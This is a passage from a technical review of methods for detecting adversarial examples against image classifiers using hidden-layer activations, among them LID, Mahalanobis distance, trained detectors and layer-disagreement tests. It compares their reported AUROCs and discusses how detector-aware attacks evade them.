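Differences between the networks, as well as the size of the change, may explain part of the conflict with Feinman and colleagues. Both papers with good results for density on CIFAR-10 used a 12-layer convolutional network that classified 83% to 85% of clean images correctly. Carlini and Wagner used a ResNet that was 91.5% accurate. In a later comparison on another ResNet, described below, a detector based on density and softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56 against the Carlini-Wagner attack. A more accurate network may produce activations that are closer together within each class, with those of attacked images among them, but none of these experiments varied the network while keeping everything else fixed.

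On MNIST, a detector-aware attack succeeded with a mean L2 distortion of 3.81, compared with 2.05 for an undefended network. Carlini and Wagner noted that people begin to see changes of this size. The attack optimized each adversarial image for a density above that of half the training images, so a threshold strict enough to catch these adversarial images would also flag about half the training images.

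The attack succeeded with the same distortion even when the attacker did not have the detector's training data. In this test, the detector used 95% of the training data and the attacker estimated density from only the other 5%.

Carlini and Wagner suggest that the score resists attacks better on MNIST because it amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier on learned features, and similar classifiers were already known to be robust on MNIST. If so, this robustness reflects a property of the dataset, like the black borders of its images.

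### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Density depends on how many training images are nearby. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) depends on how quickly that number grows with distance. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of points within it. On a flat surface it quadruples it. If the number grows from V₁ to V₂ as the radius grows from r₁ to r₂, the dimension is

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

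which is ln 4 / ln 2 = 2 for the surface. For a continuous distribution, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The LID at x is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r goes to zero, and if F(r) is proportional to rᵐ, this is exactly m.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, estimated it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours in a sample of clean images:

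LID(x) = −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/r_k)]

If three neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693 and 0. Their mean is −0.693, so the estimate is 1.44. If the distances are 3, 3.5 and 4, the mean is −0.140 and the estimate is 7.1. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but the second estimate is higher because the neighbours are at more similar distances.

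The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate doesn't change if all distances double, so it can distinguish points that have the same density. Ma and colleagues constructed two points with the same kernel density, the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same mean distance to those neighbours, but with LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

Ma and colleagues took a high value as a sign that an image had left the surface of natural data. An attack can change every pixel, so it can move an image in far more directions than the surface has dimensions. The attacked image's neighbours should then come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions than any one surface.

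The estimate can also be high simply because the image is far from a cluster of neighbours compared with the cluster's size. If all the neighbours lie in a cluster of diameter 1, and the nearest is at distance 10 from the image, every ratio r_k/rᵢ is at most 1.1. The estimate is then at least 1/ln 1.1, or about 10.5, even if the cluster is a one-dimensional line.

### Fitting LID to each attack

To build a detector, Ma and colleagues computed the LID at every layer of the network. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers, including the input and the softmax output, so each image had 26 LID values. They estimated each value from a sample of 100 clean images, using the 20 nearest neighbours on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 on SVHN. For each attack, they trained a separate logistic regression on the values from all layers to distinguish that attack's adversarial examples from clean and noisy images.

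The CIFAR-10 results below also include kernel density, whose bandwidth was tuned for the highest average AUROC over the attacks. In the last column, the regression was trained only on examples of a fast gradient attack, essentially FGSM.

| Attack | Density | LID, fitted on the same attack | LID, fitted on fast gradient only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.649 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| BIM, stopped at the flip | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
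| BIM, continued | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| JSMA | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.914 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

LID detected every attack better than density did, on MNIST and SVHN as well. When Ma and colleagues fitted it only on the fast gradient attack, it still detected the others, though less well.

In the CIFAR-10 network, the LID began to separate attacked images from unattacked ones only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly at the softmax output. This casts some doubt on the explanation that attacked images leave the surface of natural images, because leaving it should affect the early layers too.

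Another possible explanation is the sample size. With ten classes, a sample of 100 images contains about ten per class, so the 20 nearest neighbours usually include images from other classes. For example, a clean image with ten neighbours from its own class at distance 1 and ten others at distance 10 has an estimated LID of 0.87. If an attack leaves an image between classes, with ten neighbours at distance 6 and ten at distance 10, the estimate is 3.9. But if the attack continues until the image is among those of the wrong class, the distances can again be 1 and 10, which returns the estimate to 0.87.

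If this explanation is right, LID mostly detects images that lie between classes, and a sufficiently confident attack should evade it. The high AUROC for the continued version of BIM seems to contradict this, but that attack may overshoot the wrong class, as its density results suggest.

### High-confidence attacks on LID

Ma and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade their detector, adding a penalty for high LID to the Carlini-Wagner attack and trying it on 1,000 images. The attack failed every time against the full detector on all three datasets. Against a detector that used only one layer, it failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. They concluded that taking LID into account does not help an attacker.

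Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined this test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attack had no limit on distortion, so a clean image of another class would have counted as a success. The 100% failure rate therefore showed that the search had got stuck. LID depends on which training images are the nearest neighbours, and these change as the attack alters the image, so the gradient computed for the current neighbours can point in a poor direction.

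Athalye and colleagues then made high-confidence adversarial examples for the CIFAR-10 classifier alone, ignoring the detector. They changed each pixel value by at most 0.015, or about 4 brightness levels. The classifier's accuracy fell to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the attacked images (its true positive rate) and 2% of the unaltered ones (its false positive rate).

The detectors in this test were trained on examples of the Carlini-Wagner attack and of FGSM. Ma and colleagues had trained theirs on low-confidence examples and left attacks with other confidence settings for future work. They also told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend LID as a defence. The result still undermines Ma and colleagues' broader claim that adversarial regions have a high dimension. Athalye and colleagues ask whether a high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or only a by-product of certain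 attacks, and the results of their attack support the second explanation.

An obvious repair is to train the detector on confident attacks as well. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tried this. They varied κ, the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and fitted a new detector for each value. They also fitted one detector on a mixture of all five values. The CIFAR-10 results were:

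| Confidence κ | AUROC, fitted on the same κ | Share detected | AUROC, fitted on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 89% | 0.842 |
| 10 | 0.939 | 65% | 0.832 |
| 20 | 0.832 | 43% | 0.822 |
| 30 | 0.829 | 43% | 0.820 |
| 40 | 0.829 | 40% | 0.821 |

Even when trained on exactly the attack it would face, the detector missed more than half of the adversarial images when κ was 20 or higher. Training on the mixture made the results worse for every value of κ, especially κ = 0. This surprised Lu, Chen and Yu, but it would follow if low-confidence attacks raised the LID in some layers and high-confidence attacks lowered it in the same layers, because the regression gives each layer only one weight, which can't suit both kinds of attack. Lu, Chen and Yu did not report the LID values needed to check this, or the false positive rates that accompanied their detection rates.

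They also tried the elastic-net attack (EAD), which penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes as well as their L2 norm. The detector was weaker against this attack even at low confidence (κ = 0), with an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.822 or 0.939, depending on the rule for choosing the final image.

The last experiment tested whether attacked images made with a different network transferred to the classifier. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged only 1% to 23% of these images, but most of them were not adversarial examples for that classifier. It still labelled 96% correctly for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0 and 84% at κ = 40. The MNIST results are more informative because at κ = 40 the classifier labelled only 5% of the transferred images correctly. The detector flagged 36%.

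*GradID* (2025) repeats the hypothesis that attacks raise the local dimension around an image, but its detector uses gradients with respect to the weights. It predicts that these gradients fill fewer dimensions for adversarial examples than for natural images, because the loss around an adversarial example should be so sharp that the gradients become highly correlated. This argument seems to require the loss to vary sharply around attacked images, but the gradient-norm results suggest that it often does not when the images are far beyond the decision boundary.

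### Mahalanobis distance

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, although the activations of clean images vary much more in some directions than in others. Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by measuring each deviation relative to the usual spread. Suppose the activations of a class have mean zero, variance 4 in the first direction and variance 0.25 in the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is therefore one standard deviation from the mean, which is unremarkable, while the second is four standard deviations away.

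Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this distance to detect both unfamiliar images and attacks. For each class c, they computed the mean μ_c of the activations f(x) over the N_c training images of that class. They then pooled the deviations of all N training images into one covariance matrix, which all classes share:

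Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

where the inner sum runs over the images of class c. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max_c [−(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Unlike kernel density, M(x) uses the nearest class, even if the network predicts a different one. A low M(x) means the image is far from every class.

The justification comes from a model in which the activations of each class follow a normal distribution with the shared covariance. Expanding half the squared distance gives

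−½(f − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f − μ_c) = μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c − ½fᵀΣ⁻¹f

The first two terms are a linear function of f, like the logits in the last layer of a network. The third is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. Under this model, softmax probabilities therefore show which class is nearest to f, but not how far f is from all of them.

For example, if a single activation f has mean −1 in one class and 1 in the other, with variance 1 in both, the softmax confidence is 0.88 at f = 1, the centre of the second class. At f = 10, the confidence is above 0.99999999, although the point is nine standard deviations from the nearest mean. The Mahalanobis score would flag this point but miss an attack that stops near f = 1, where the score is normal.

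The activations of a trained network need not follow this model. Lee and colleagues checked it by assigning each test image to the nearest class mean, which was about as accurate as using the softmax. This is stronger evidence that the means are in the right place than that the distribution has the right shape far from them, where the detector has to work.

### Design and results of the Mahalanobis detector

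The full detector computes a score at the end of each block of layers, after averaging every channel over the image to keep the covariance matrices small. Before measuring each score, it changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the score, because this separated normal and abnormal images better in the paper's experiments with unfamiliar images. A logistic regression then combines the scores.

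The means and covariances come from clean training images only. The regression weights and the size of the nudge come from attacked examples, so the complete detector is fitted on attacks, although the score of a single layer is not. Lee and colleagues fitted the detector on 10% of the test images and evaluated it on the rest.

On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they compared it with LID and with a regression on kernel density and softmax confidence. "Same" means the detector was trained on the attack it was tested on, and "FGSM" means it was trained only on FGSM.

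| Attack | Density and confidence, same | LID, same | Mahalanobis, same | Density and confidence, FGSM | LID, FGSM | Mahalanobis, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.162 | 0.954 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.768 | 0.719 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.563 | 0.775 | 0.939 |

The Mahalanobis detector was the best in every column pair of this table. Across two types of network and three datasets, it lost only one of 24 comparisons in which the detectors had seen the attack, to LID on DeepFool. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack it raised the AUROC from LID's 0.822 to 0.958. (The introduction to the paper gives nearly the same two numbers as detection rates at a 5% false positive rate, but the results table lists them as AUROCs.)

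LID did much worse here than in the original experiments, where its AUROC against the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.989. Lu, Chen and Yu reproduced that value at κ = 0, but they used the same network as Ma and colleagues. The AUROC of a distance score therefore seems to depend on the network as much as on the score, so comparing values from papers that use different networks can be misleading.

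A detector fitted on one attack can score clean images as more adversarial than images from another attack, as the 0.162 in the table shows. On a DenseNet, another type of image classifier, the figure was 0.031, so clean images nearly always scored as more adversarial than BIM images. The regression probably learned from FGSM to flag low confidence, whereas BIM produced very high confidence. The Mahalanobis detector avoided this reversal, but its results on DeepFool depended heavily on the training attack. On a ResNet trained on SVHN, its AUROC fell from 0.957 to 0.722 when it was trained only on FGSM, below the density detector's 0.843.

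For DeepFool on a DenseNet, scores from earlier layers often distinguished attacked images better than scores from the last layer, whereas LID worked best at the output. This is a reason to use several layers, but an operator then needs attacked examples to find suitable weights for them. All the attacks in the comparison were blind.

### Robust covariance estimates in 2026

In *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score uses the same covariance for every class, and that a few bad training images can distort the estimate of that covariance.

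Sharing one variance across classes can hide an image that is clearly abnormal for its class. Suppose that, along one direction, one class has a variance of 4 and another class of the same size has a variance of 0.25. The shared variance is 2.125, so an image at distance 2 from either mean gets a squared distance of 4/2.125, or about 1.9. With separate variances, the squared distance would be 1 for the first class and 16 for the second.

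Separate matrices need more data because each is estimated from the images of only one class. Zhang and colleagues compromise by multiplying a common matrix, entry by entry, by a class-specific one. To limit the influence of bad data, they use the minimum covariance determinant, which searches for the subset of h images whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the most compact subset. A second version discards individual activations instead of whole images.

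They prove that the estimates stay bounded under heavy contamination. For instance, if the method keeps 750 of the 1,000 training images in each class, as many as 250 corrupted images per class can't push the estimates to infinity. The proof covers corrupted training data, but not an attacker who leaves the training data alone and looks for an image with a normal score.

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to both adversarial images and machine-written text. They call it black-box because the activations can come from any pretrained model the operator can access. If the activations come from the protected classifier, the method is a white-box detector in the sense used here. The basic score is still the one Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018, the distance to the nearest class.

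### Nearest neighbours and autoencoders

The simplest distance score is the distance to the k-th nearest training image in a hidden layer, or the mean distance to the k nearest. It needs no bandwidth and no assumption about the shape of a class, but the operator has to choose k and store the activations. Three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 have a mean distance of 2.33, and three at 3, 3.5 and 4 have a mean of 3.5. The third neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, so the k-th-neighbour score with k = 3 can't distinguish them, while LID gives 1.44 and 7.1.

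Unlike LID, these scores depend on the scale of the distances. A single threshold for all classes can therefore flag a clean image from a varied class, because all its neighbours are far away, and miss an attacked image that lands in a compact class, because many of its neighbours are close.

Layer-wise autoencoders replace the stored activations with a small network for each layer. An encoder E compresses the activations h into fewer numbers and a decoder D tries to restore them. The operator trains both on clean images, and the score is the reconstruction error,

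‖h − D(E(h))‖²

The autoencoder's reconstruction error should be large for activations unlike those in training, because it has learned to restore only common patterns. Training the autoencoder requires no attacked images, but combining the errors of several layers by regression would again require them.

Unlike Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder's reconstruction error can miss an extreme value in a direction that the autoencoder has learned to reproduce. For the class with variances 4 and 0.25, a linear autoencoder that keeps a single number keeps the first direction, where the data vary most. Its error is 0 for the point (2, 0) and 4 for (0, 2). The error is also 0 for (20, 0), although that point is ten standard deviations from the mean and has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 100. Nonlinear autoencoders don't necessarily behave this way, but training on clean images doesn't force them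 to reconstruct extreme values badly.

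## Trained detectors on hidden activations, and disagreement between layers

A trained detector is a second network that learns what to measure in the hidden activations by training on inputs labelled "clean" or "adversarial". The distance scores instead measure quantities chosen in advance, and use attacked images, if at all, only to choose weights and thresholds.

For an input with activations a, the second network outputs a probability D(a) that the input is adversarial. Training minimises −log D(a) on adversarial examples and −log(1 − D(a)) on clean ones. With equal numbers of both, the best possible output is

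D(a) = p_adv(a) / (p_adv(a) + p_clean(a))

where p_adv and p_clean are the densities of the activations in the two groups. If some activations are nine times as common among attacked images as among clean ones, D is 0.9 for them.

However, p_adv describes only the attacks in the training set. If a new attack produces activations that are common on clean images but rare in the training attacks, D is low and the detector accepts the image. Where both densities are close to zero, the training data hardly constrain D.

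### Early detectors and a stronger attack

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on the activations of intermediate layers in a ResNet that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Carlini and Wagner tested a version that reads the output of the first residual block and confirmed that it caught 99% of the adversarial examples from two simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA.

The result was much worse for blind examples of the Carlini-Wagner attack. The detector was hard to train, so they tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights. Their best version caught 81% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 28%. If one image in a hundred were adversarial, it would raise about 34 false alarms for every attack it caught.

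Li and Li's detector from the same period checks several convolutional layers in turn. At each layer, it applies principal component analysis, which re-expresses the activations along the directions in which they vary most, and a linear classifier then accepts or rejects the image. The image passes only if every stage accepts it. In Li and Li's own tests on ImageNet with L-BFGS, an early attack, the first stage caught 80% of the adversarial images with no false positives.

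Such a cascade works well if each stage has almost no false positives, because later stages can then add detections while rejecting few additional clean images. Otherwise the false positives accumulate. If each of k stages independently rejects a share f of the clean images, the cascade rejects 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ of them. With f = 0.37 and five stages, it rejects 90% of the clean images.

Carlini and Wagner trained the stages on examples of their own attack and tested them on the same attack. The table compares the first stage with Metzen's detector and with networks that look for attacks in the pixels:

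| Detector | Dataset | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that read the pixels | CIFAR-10 | 70% | 40% |
| Metzen's detector | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 28% |
| Li and Li, first stage | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 40% |
| Li and Li, first stage | MNIST | 62% | 37% |

The complete cascade had false positive rates of 92% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner did not repeat the test on ImageNet, where Li and Li had found good results, but argued that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack.

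Metzen's detector was better than the pixel-based networks on both rates, so the hidden activations seem to contain useful information. It was also slightly harder to evade. A detector-aware attack raised the mean L2 distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, or 34%, compared with less than 5% for the pixel-based networks on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, however, the change grew only from about 0.8 to 1.0 brightness levels out of 255, which is too small to see.

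An attacker can evade a trained detector without having access to it. Carlini and Wagner trained two detectors on separate halves of the MNIST training data and attacked one of them. The resulting images evaded the other detector 84% of the time, and 98% of the time when the distortion was 28% larger.

### Dense-Layer Analysis

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (*DLA*, 2019) built a detector that uses only the activations of the dense layers, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer. In image classifiers, these are usually the last layers. The idea came from software testing, where researchers had begun to record which units a set of test inputs activates. Sperl and colleagues expected adversarial examples to activate the dense layers in a characteristic pattern.

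Their detector takes four steps to build:

1. The operator attacks the training images and keeps the altered images that the classifier gets wrong.
2. The classifier runs on the clean and the attacked images.
3. The operator joins the activations of all dense layers into one long list for each image.
4. A second network with six dense layers, called the alarm model, learns to separate the two groups of lists.

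Sperl and colleagues trained a separate alarm model for each of five attacks and one more on all the attacks together. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of attacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of attacks missed. A perfect detector scores 1. When half of the test images are adversarial, as they roughly were here, a detector that flags everything scores 2/3, so an F1 of 0.7 is a poor result.

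| Attack | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | CIFAR-10, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.988 | 0.847 | 0.815 |
| BIM | 0.990 | 0.852 | 0.832 |
| PGD | 0.991 | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| DeepFool | 0.981 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.977 | 0.733 | 0.727 |

Each alarm model in this table was tested on the same attack it was trained on. Detection was nearly perfect on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the average false positive rate was 22% and the models missed 16% of the attacks. The CIFAR-10 model for the Carlini-Wagner attack did little better than flagging every image.

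Sperl and colleagues tested each alarm model on all the attacks to see whether it recognised ones it had not trained on. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the average F1 for the Carlini-Wagner attack was 0.500. This average covers six alarm models, including two that had trained on the attack and scored 0.733 and 0.741, so the other four must have averaged about 0.38. At a false positive rate of 22%, an F1 of 0.38 means catching only about 29% of the attacks, which is hardly better than chance.

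FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool examples had average scores of about 0.8 on both CIFAR-10 networks, so the alarm models generalized across these attacks. Alarm models trained on other attacks missed the strongest attack in the test, however. Sperl and colleagues concluded that their method would most likely detect future, unknown attacks, but their results support this only for new attacks that resemble the old ones.

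The alarm model trained on all attacks probably performs worse than its highest score suggests. On the small CIFAR-10 network, it scored between 0.741 and 0.772 against each attack separately, but 0.932 on a test set that combined all the attacks. If that set contained six attacked images for every clean one, a detector that flagged every image would score 0.923.

Two further tests examined what the alarm models detect. When the clean group also included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, the score for FGSM fell from 0.988 to 0.896 on LeNet and from 0.815 to 0.791 on the ResNet, so the models mostly detect something other than noise. Sperl and colleagues also tried and failed to train an alarm model to recognise the classifier's ordinary mistakes. They take this as evidence that attacks leave a distinct pattern in the dense layers.

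The method needs only dense-layer activations, so it also applies to text and sound. Its F1 score was 0.960 on film reviews, where the attack replaced individual words, and 0.820 on DeepSpeech, a speech transcription network. Because recordings vary in length, the alarm model for speech had to process the activations as a sequence. Each test used a single attack, which the alarm model had been trained on.

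When the attack took the detector into account, it still succeeded on 99% of the MNIST images, with a mean L2 distortion 62% higher than without the detector. On the small CIFAR-10 network it succeeded on 84%, and the mean distortion rose from 0.14 to 5.06 (about 0.6 to 23 brightness levels per pixel value). Sperl and colleagues compare this with a rise of only 10% for related detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study. But Carlini and Wagner also found a 34% rise for Metzen's detector and a fivefold rise for dropout.

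A 36-fold increase is so large that a failed search is a more plausible explanation than a robust detector. The test used the same attack settings with and without the detector, and settings that work well against a classifier alone may work poorly against the classifier and detector together. A 2021 study defeated Dense-Layer Analysis (described in the section on tests in which the attacker knows the detector).

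### Looking for disagreement between layers

Some detectors need no adversarial examples for training. They learn from clean images how activations in different layers normally relate to each other, and they flag an image when its activations don't follow that pattern.

One of these is Neural-network Invariant Checking (NIC), which Shiqing Ma, Liu and colleagues published in 2019. They are a different group from the one behind LID. As Sperl and colleagues describe it, NIC extracts value invariants, which are regularities in the activations within a layer, and provenance invariants, which are regularities in how one layer leads to the next. It checks both with a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single class. Because layers differ in size and meaning, NIC makes them comparable with small additional classifiers that predict a label from each layer's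 activations.

Suppose 40% of clean images look like cats at layer 5 and 40% look like dogs at layer 6, but only 1% do both. An attacked image that does both is normal at each layer and unusual only in how it changes between them, so checking each layer separately would miss it. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) object that the additional classifiers only approximate the network and may add redundant information that makes detection harder, but they did not compare their detector with NIC.

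Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, start from a more specific hypothesis. They suppose that the effect of an attack grows abruptly at a few places in the network instead of gradually. To measure this, they compare an image with an altered copy. Let dₖ be the squared difference between their activations at layer k, divided by the number of activations. The growth from one layer to the next is

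Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / dₖ

If the differences at five layers are 0.010, 0.012, 0.012, 0.120 and 0.130, the ratios of each difference to the previous one are 1.2, 1, 10 and 1.08. The largest ratio makes up 75% of their sum.

Yun and colleagues measured these ratios for 12 combinations of dataset and network. At least one ratio exceeded its normal range for 88% of attacked images, but for only 4% of images that were cropped, flipped or altered with random noise. For attacked images, the largest ratio made up 70% of the sum on average. These figures support the hypothesis, but in use, the detector has to measure whether the layers agree from a single image.

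### Recovery and logit tests

Yun and colleagues use two scores for this purpose. For the recovery test (RT), small networks learn on clean images to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack has changed the relation between the layers, the reconstruction should fail at some of them. With eₖ for the squared error at layer k and n for the number of reconstructed layers, the score is

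RT(x) = [log n − H(softmax(e))] · log(mean of the eₖ)

where H is the entropy. The bracket is zero when all layers have the same error and grows when one layer dominates. With three layers and errors of (2, 2, 2), the score is 0. With errors of (1, 1, 4), the mean is also 2, but the score is 0.51. If the mean error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, and a concentrated error then lowers the score.

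The recovery test ends at the last hidden layer. A logit test (LT) covers the step from there to the output. It uses up to six slight transformations of the image, which the operator tunes on clean images so that they change the hidden activations but hardly change the output. The score is the average over these transformations of

log(H(x) · Δoutput + ε) − log(Δhidden + ε)

Here H(x) is the entropy of the original output, Δoutput and Δhidden measure how much the transformation changes the output and the hidden layers, and ε is a small constant. The score is high if the output changes a lot while the hidden layers change little. The factor H(x) gives the score the same weakness as confidence scores. In the earlier three-logit example, the confident attack has an entropy of 0.004 and the clean image 0.010, so the attacked image's output has to change about 2.5 times as much to get the same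 score.

To compute the combined score, RLT, the detector converts the RT and LT scores to percentiles among clean images, and then to the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution. It then adds the squares of the two values. An image at the 97.7th percentile for RT and the 84.1st for LT has the values 2 and 1, so its combined score is 5. An image at the 2.3rd percentile for RT has the value −2, which also adds 4 to the combined score. The detector therefore also flags images with unusually low scores, which some confident attacks may produce.

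The operator sets the detector's threshold using additional clean images. In one check that used 5,000 images to set the threshold and 5,000 to test it, a threshold chosen for a 5% false positive rate gave a rate of 5.6%. When the kind of clean image changed, the detector flagged too many of them until Yun and colleagues recalibrated it on images of the new kind.

For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the detector has 2.59 million parameters, 1.49 times as many as the classifier. BEYOND, a 2024 detector that uses a separate pretrained model to compare an image with altered copies of itself, needs 11.91 times as many parameters as the classifier.

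Against blind attacks, Yun and colleagues measured these AUROCs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, RT | CIFAR-10, LT | ImageNet, RT | ImageNet, LT | ImageNet, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.9993 | 0.9750 | 0.9431 | 0.9618 | 0.9760 |
| PGD | 0.9689 | 0.9861 | 0.9999 | 0.9789 | 0.9999 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.9999 | 0.9708 | 0.9218 | 0.9406 | 0.9119 |
| AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 | – | – | – |
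| Square | 0.8538 | 0.9747 | – | – | – |

Of the attacks here, the recovery test did poorly only on Square, which searches at random and uses only the classifier's outputs. Adding the two scores did not always help. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combined score did worse than either part, and for Square on CIFAR-10 it reached 0.960, below the logit test alone.

### Robust accuracy under a detector-aware attack

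For detector-aware attacks, Yun and colleagues report *robust accuracy*. Of the images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, this is the share on which the attack fails. An attack succeeds only if it changes the label and escapes the detector. If an attack changes the label on 90 of 100 such images and the detector flags 12 of those 90, then 78 attacks succeed and robust accuracy is 22%.

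The measure does not penalize a detector for wrongly rejecting clean images, so a detector that flags images at random can raise it by flagging more of them. The table compares RLT with such a detector, assuming for the random detector that every attack fools the classifier. The RLT figures are for changes of up to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and the ranges cover three versions of the attack that give different weights to evading the detector.

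| False positive rate | Robust accuracy with RLT | Flagging at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21–23% | 5% |
| 25% | 44–54% | 25% |
| 50% | 69–75% | 50% |

At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector-aware attack succeeded on nearly four images in five, while a blind attack that used 1,000 queries to the classifier left a robust accuracy of 97.6%. Even under the detector-aware attack, the detector did better than random flagging. By contrast, BEYOND had a robust accuracy of only 19% at a false positive rate of 25%, so the attack had made its altered images look more normal than clean ones.

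The true figure for RLT is probably lower than 21%, because the table counts each of the three versions separately, while an attacker could try all three on each image and keep whichever works. Yun and colleagues call for stronger detector-aware tests.

They also found that for 99.8% of 1,000 attacked images, the direction that best fooled the classifier pointed partly against the direction that best lowered the recovery score. The median cosine between the two was −0.76. This conflict makes the attacker's search harder, but the robust accuracy shows that it seldom prevents success.

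With an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy rose to 93% at a false positive rate of 5%. An attack on such a classifier generally has to change the activations more, which could make it easier to detect. But the comparison has no figure for the adversarially trained classifier alone, so it does not show how much the detector contributed.

### A matrix for each input

Other detectors try to describe the whole computation at once. Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024) object in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough* that activations depend on arbitrary choices. A ReLU unit passes positive values on and replaces negative ones with zero. If all the weights into the unit are multiplied by 10 and all the weights out of it are divided by 10, its activation becomes ten times as large, but every output of the network stays the same.

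They replace the activations by a matrix M(x) that such rescaling does not affect. For each hidden unit, they divide the value after the activation function by the value before it, which gives 1 or 0 for a ReLU unit. Replacing the activation functions with these fixed ratios turns the network into a product of matrices. Multiplying these matrices together and scaling each column by the corresponding input value gives M(x), which has one row per class and one column per pixel.

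For example, let the input be (1, 2), let the hidden weights be (1, −1) and (2, 1), and let the output weights be (1, 1) and (3, −1). The hidden units receive −1 and 4, so their ratios are 0 and 1. The matrix is

M(x) = [[2, 2], [−2, −2]]

and its rows add up to the logits, 4 and −4. Each entry gives the contribution of one pixel to one logit. In a ReLU network without bias terms, it equals the derivative of the logit with respect to the pixel, times the pixel's value. The matrix is therefore closely related to the input gradients that other detectors use.

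Leblanc and colleagues prove that the distance between the matrices of two inputs is at least as large as the distance between their logits. An attack that changes the logits must therefore change the matrix, but, as with hidden activations, the changed matrix does not necessarily look unusual.

The detector looks at entries that vary little among clean training images of the predicted class. It counts how many of them exceed a small value and rejects the image if the count is too low. Leblanc and colleagues tested it with 21 blind methods of altering images, including plain random noise, on fully connected networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures. Four of the networks gave these results:

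| Network | Clean images rejected | PGD caught | Carlini-Wagner caught | Pixle caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, 5 layers of 500 units | 2% | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| MNIST, 8 layers of 1,000 units | 22% | 96% | 99% | 21% |
| FashionMNIST, 2 layers of 10,000 units | 28% | 87% | 87% | 33% |
| FashionMNIST, 5 layers of 10,000 units | 1% | 99% | 99% | 0% |

The detector missed most examples from Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels. SparseFool and OnePixel, which also alter few pixels, were harder to detect than most other attacks. On the first network in the table, the detector caught all the examples from the other 18 methods, including random noise. It may therefore react to small changes spread over the whole picture. Such changes could stand out more against the black backgrounds of these datasets than in photographs.

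The detector has three settings, and Leblanc and colleagues chose them separately for each network by comparing results on the attacks and on clean images. They acknowledge that choosing good settings requires some adversarial examples. The published rates are probably optimistic because they come from the settings that worked best.

### Inference-provenance graphs

Ben Hmida and Khan keep the individual units and channels and represent each run of the classifier as a graph. Every unit or channel whose activation exceeds a threshold becomes a node, with the mean, size and sparsity of its activation as features. The edges carry the classifier's weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, learns to separate the graphs of clean images from those of attacked ones.

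The weights are the same for every image, so the graphs of a clean and an attacked image can differ only in their activations and in which nodes pass the threshold. The edges may still help the detector interpret the activations, but Ben Hmida and Khan leave tests of the separate contributions to future work.

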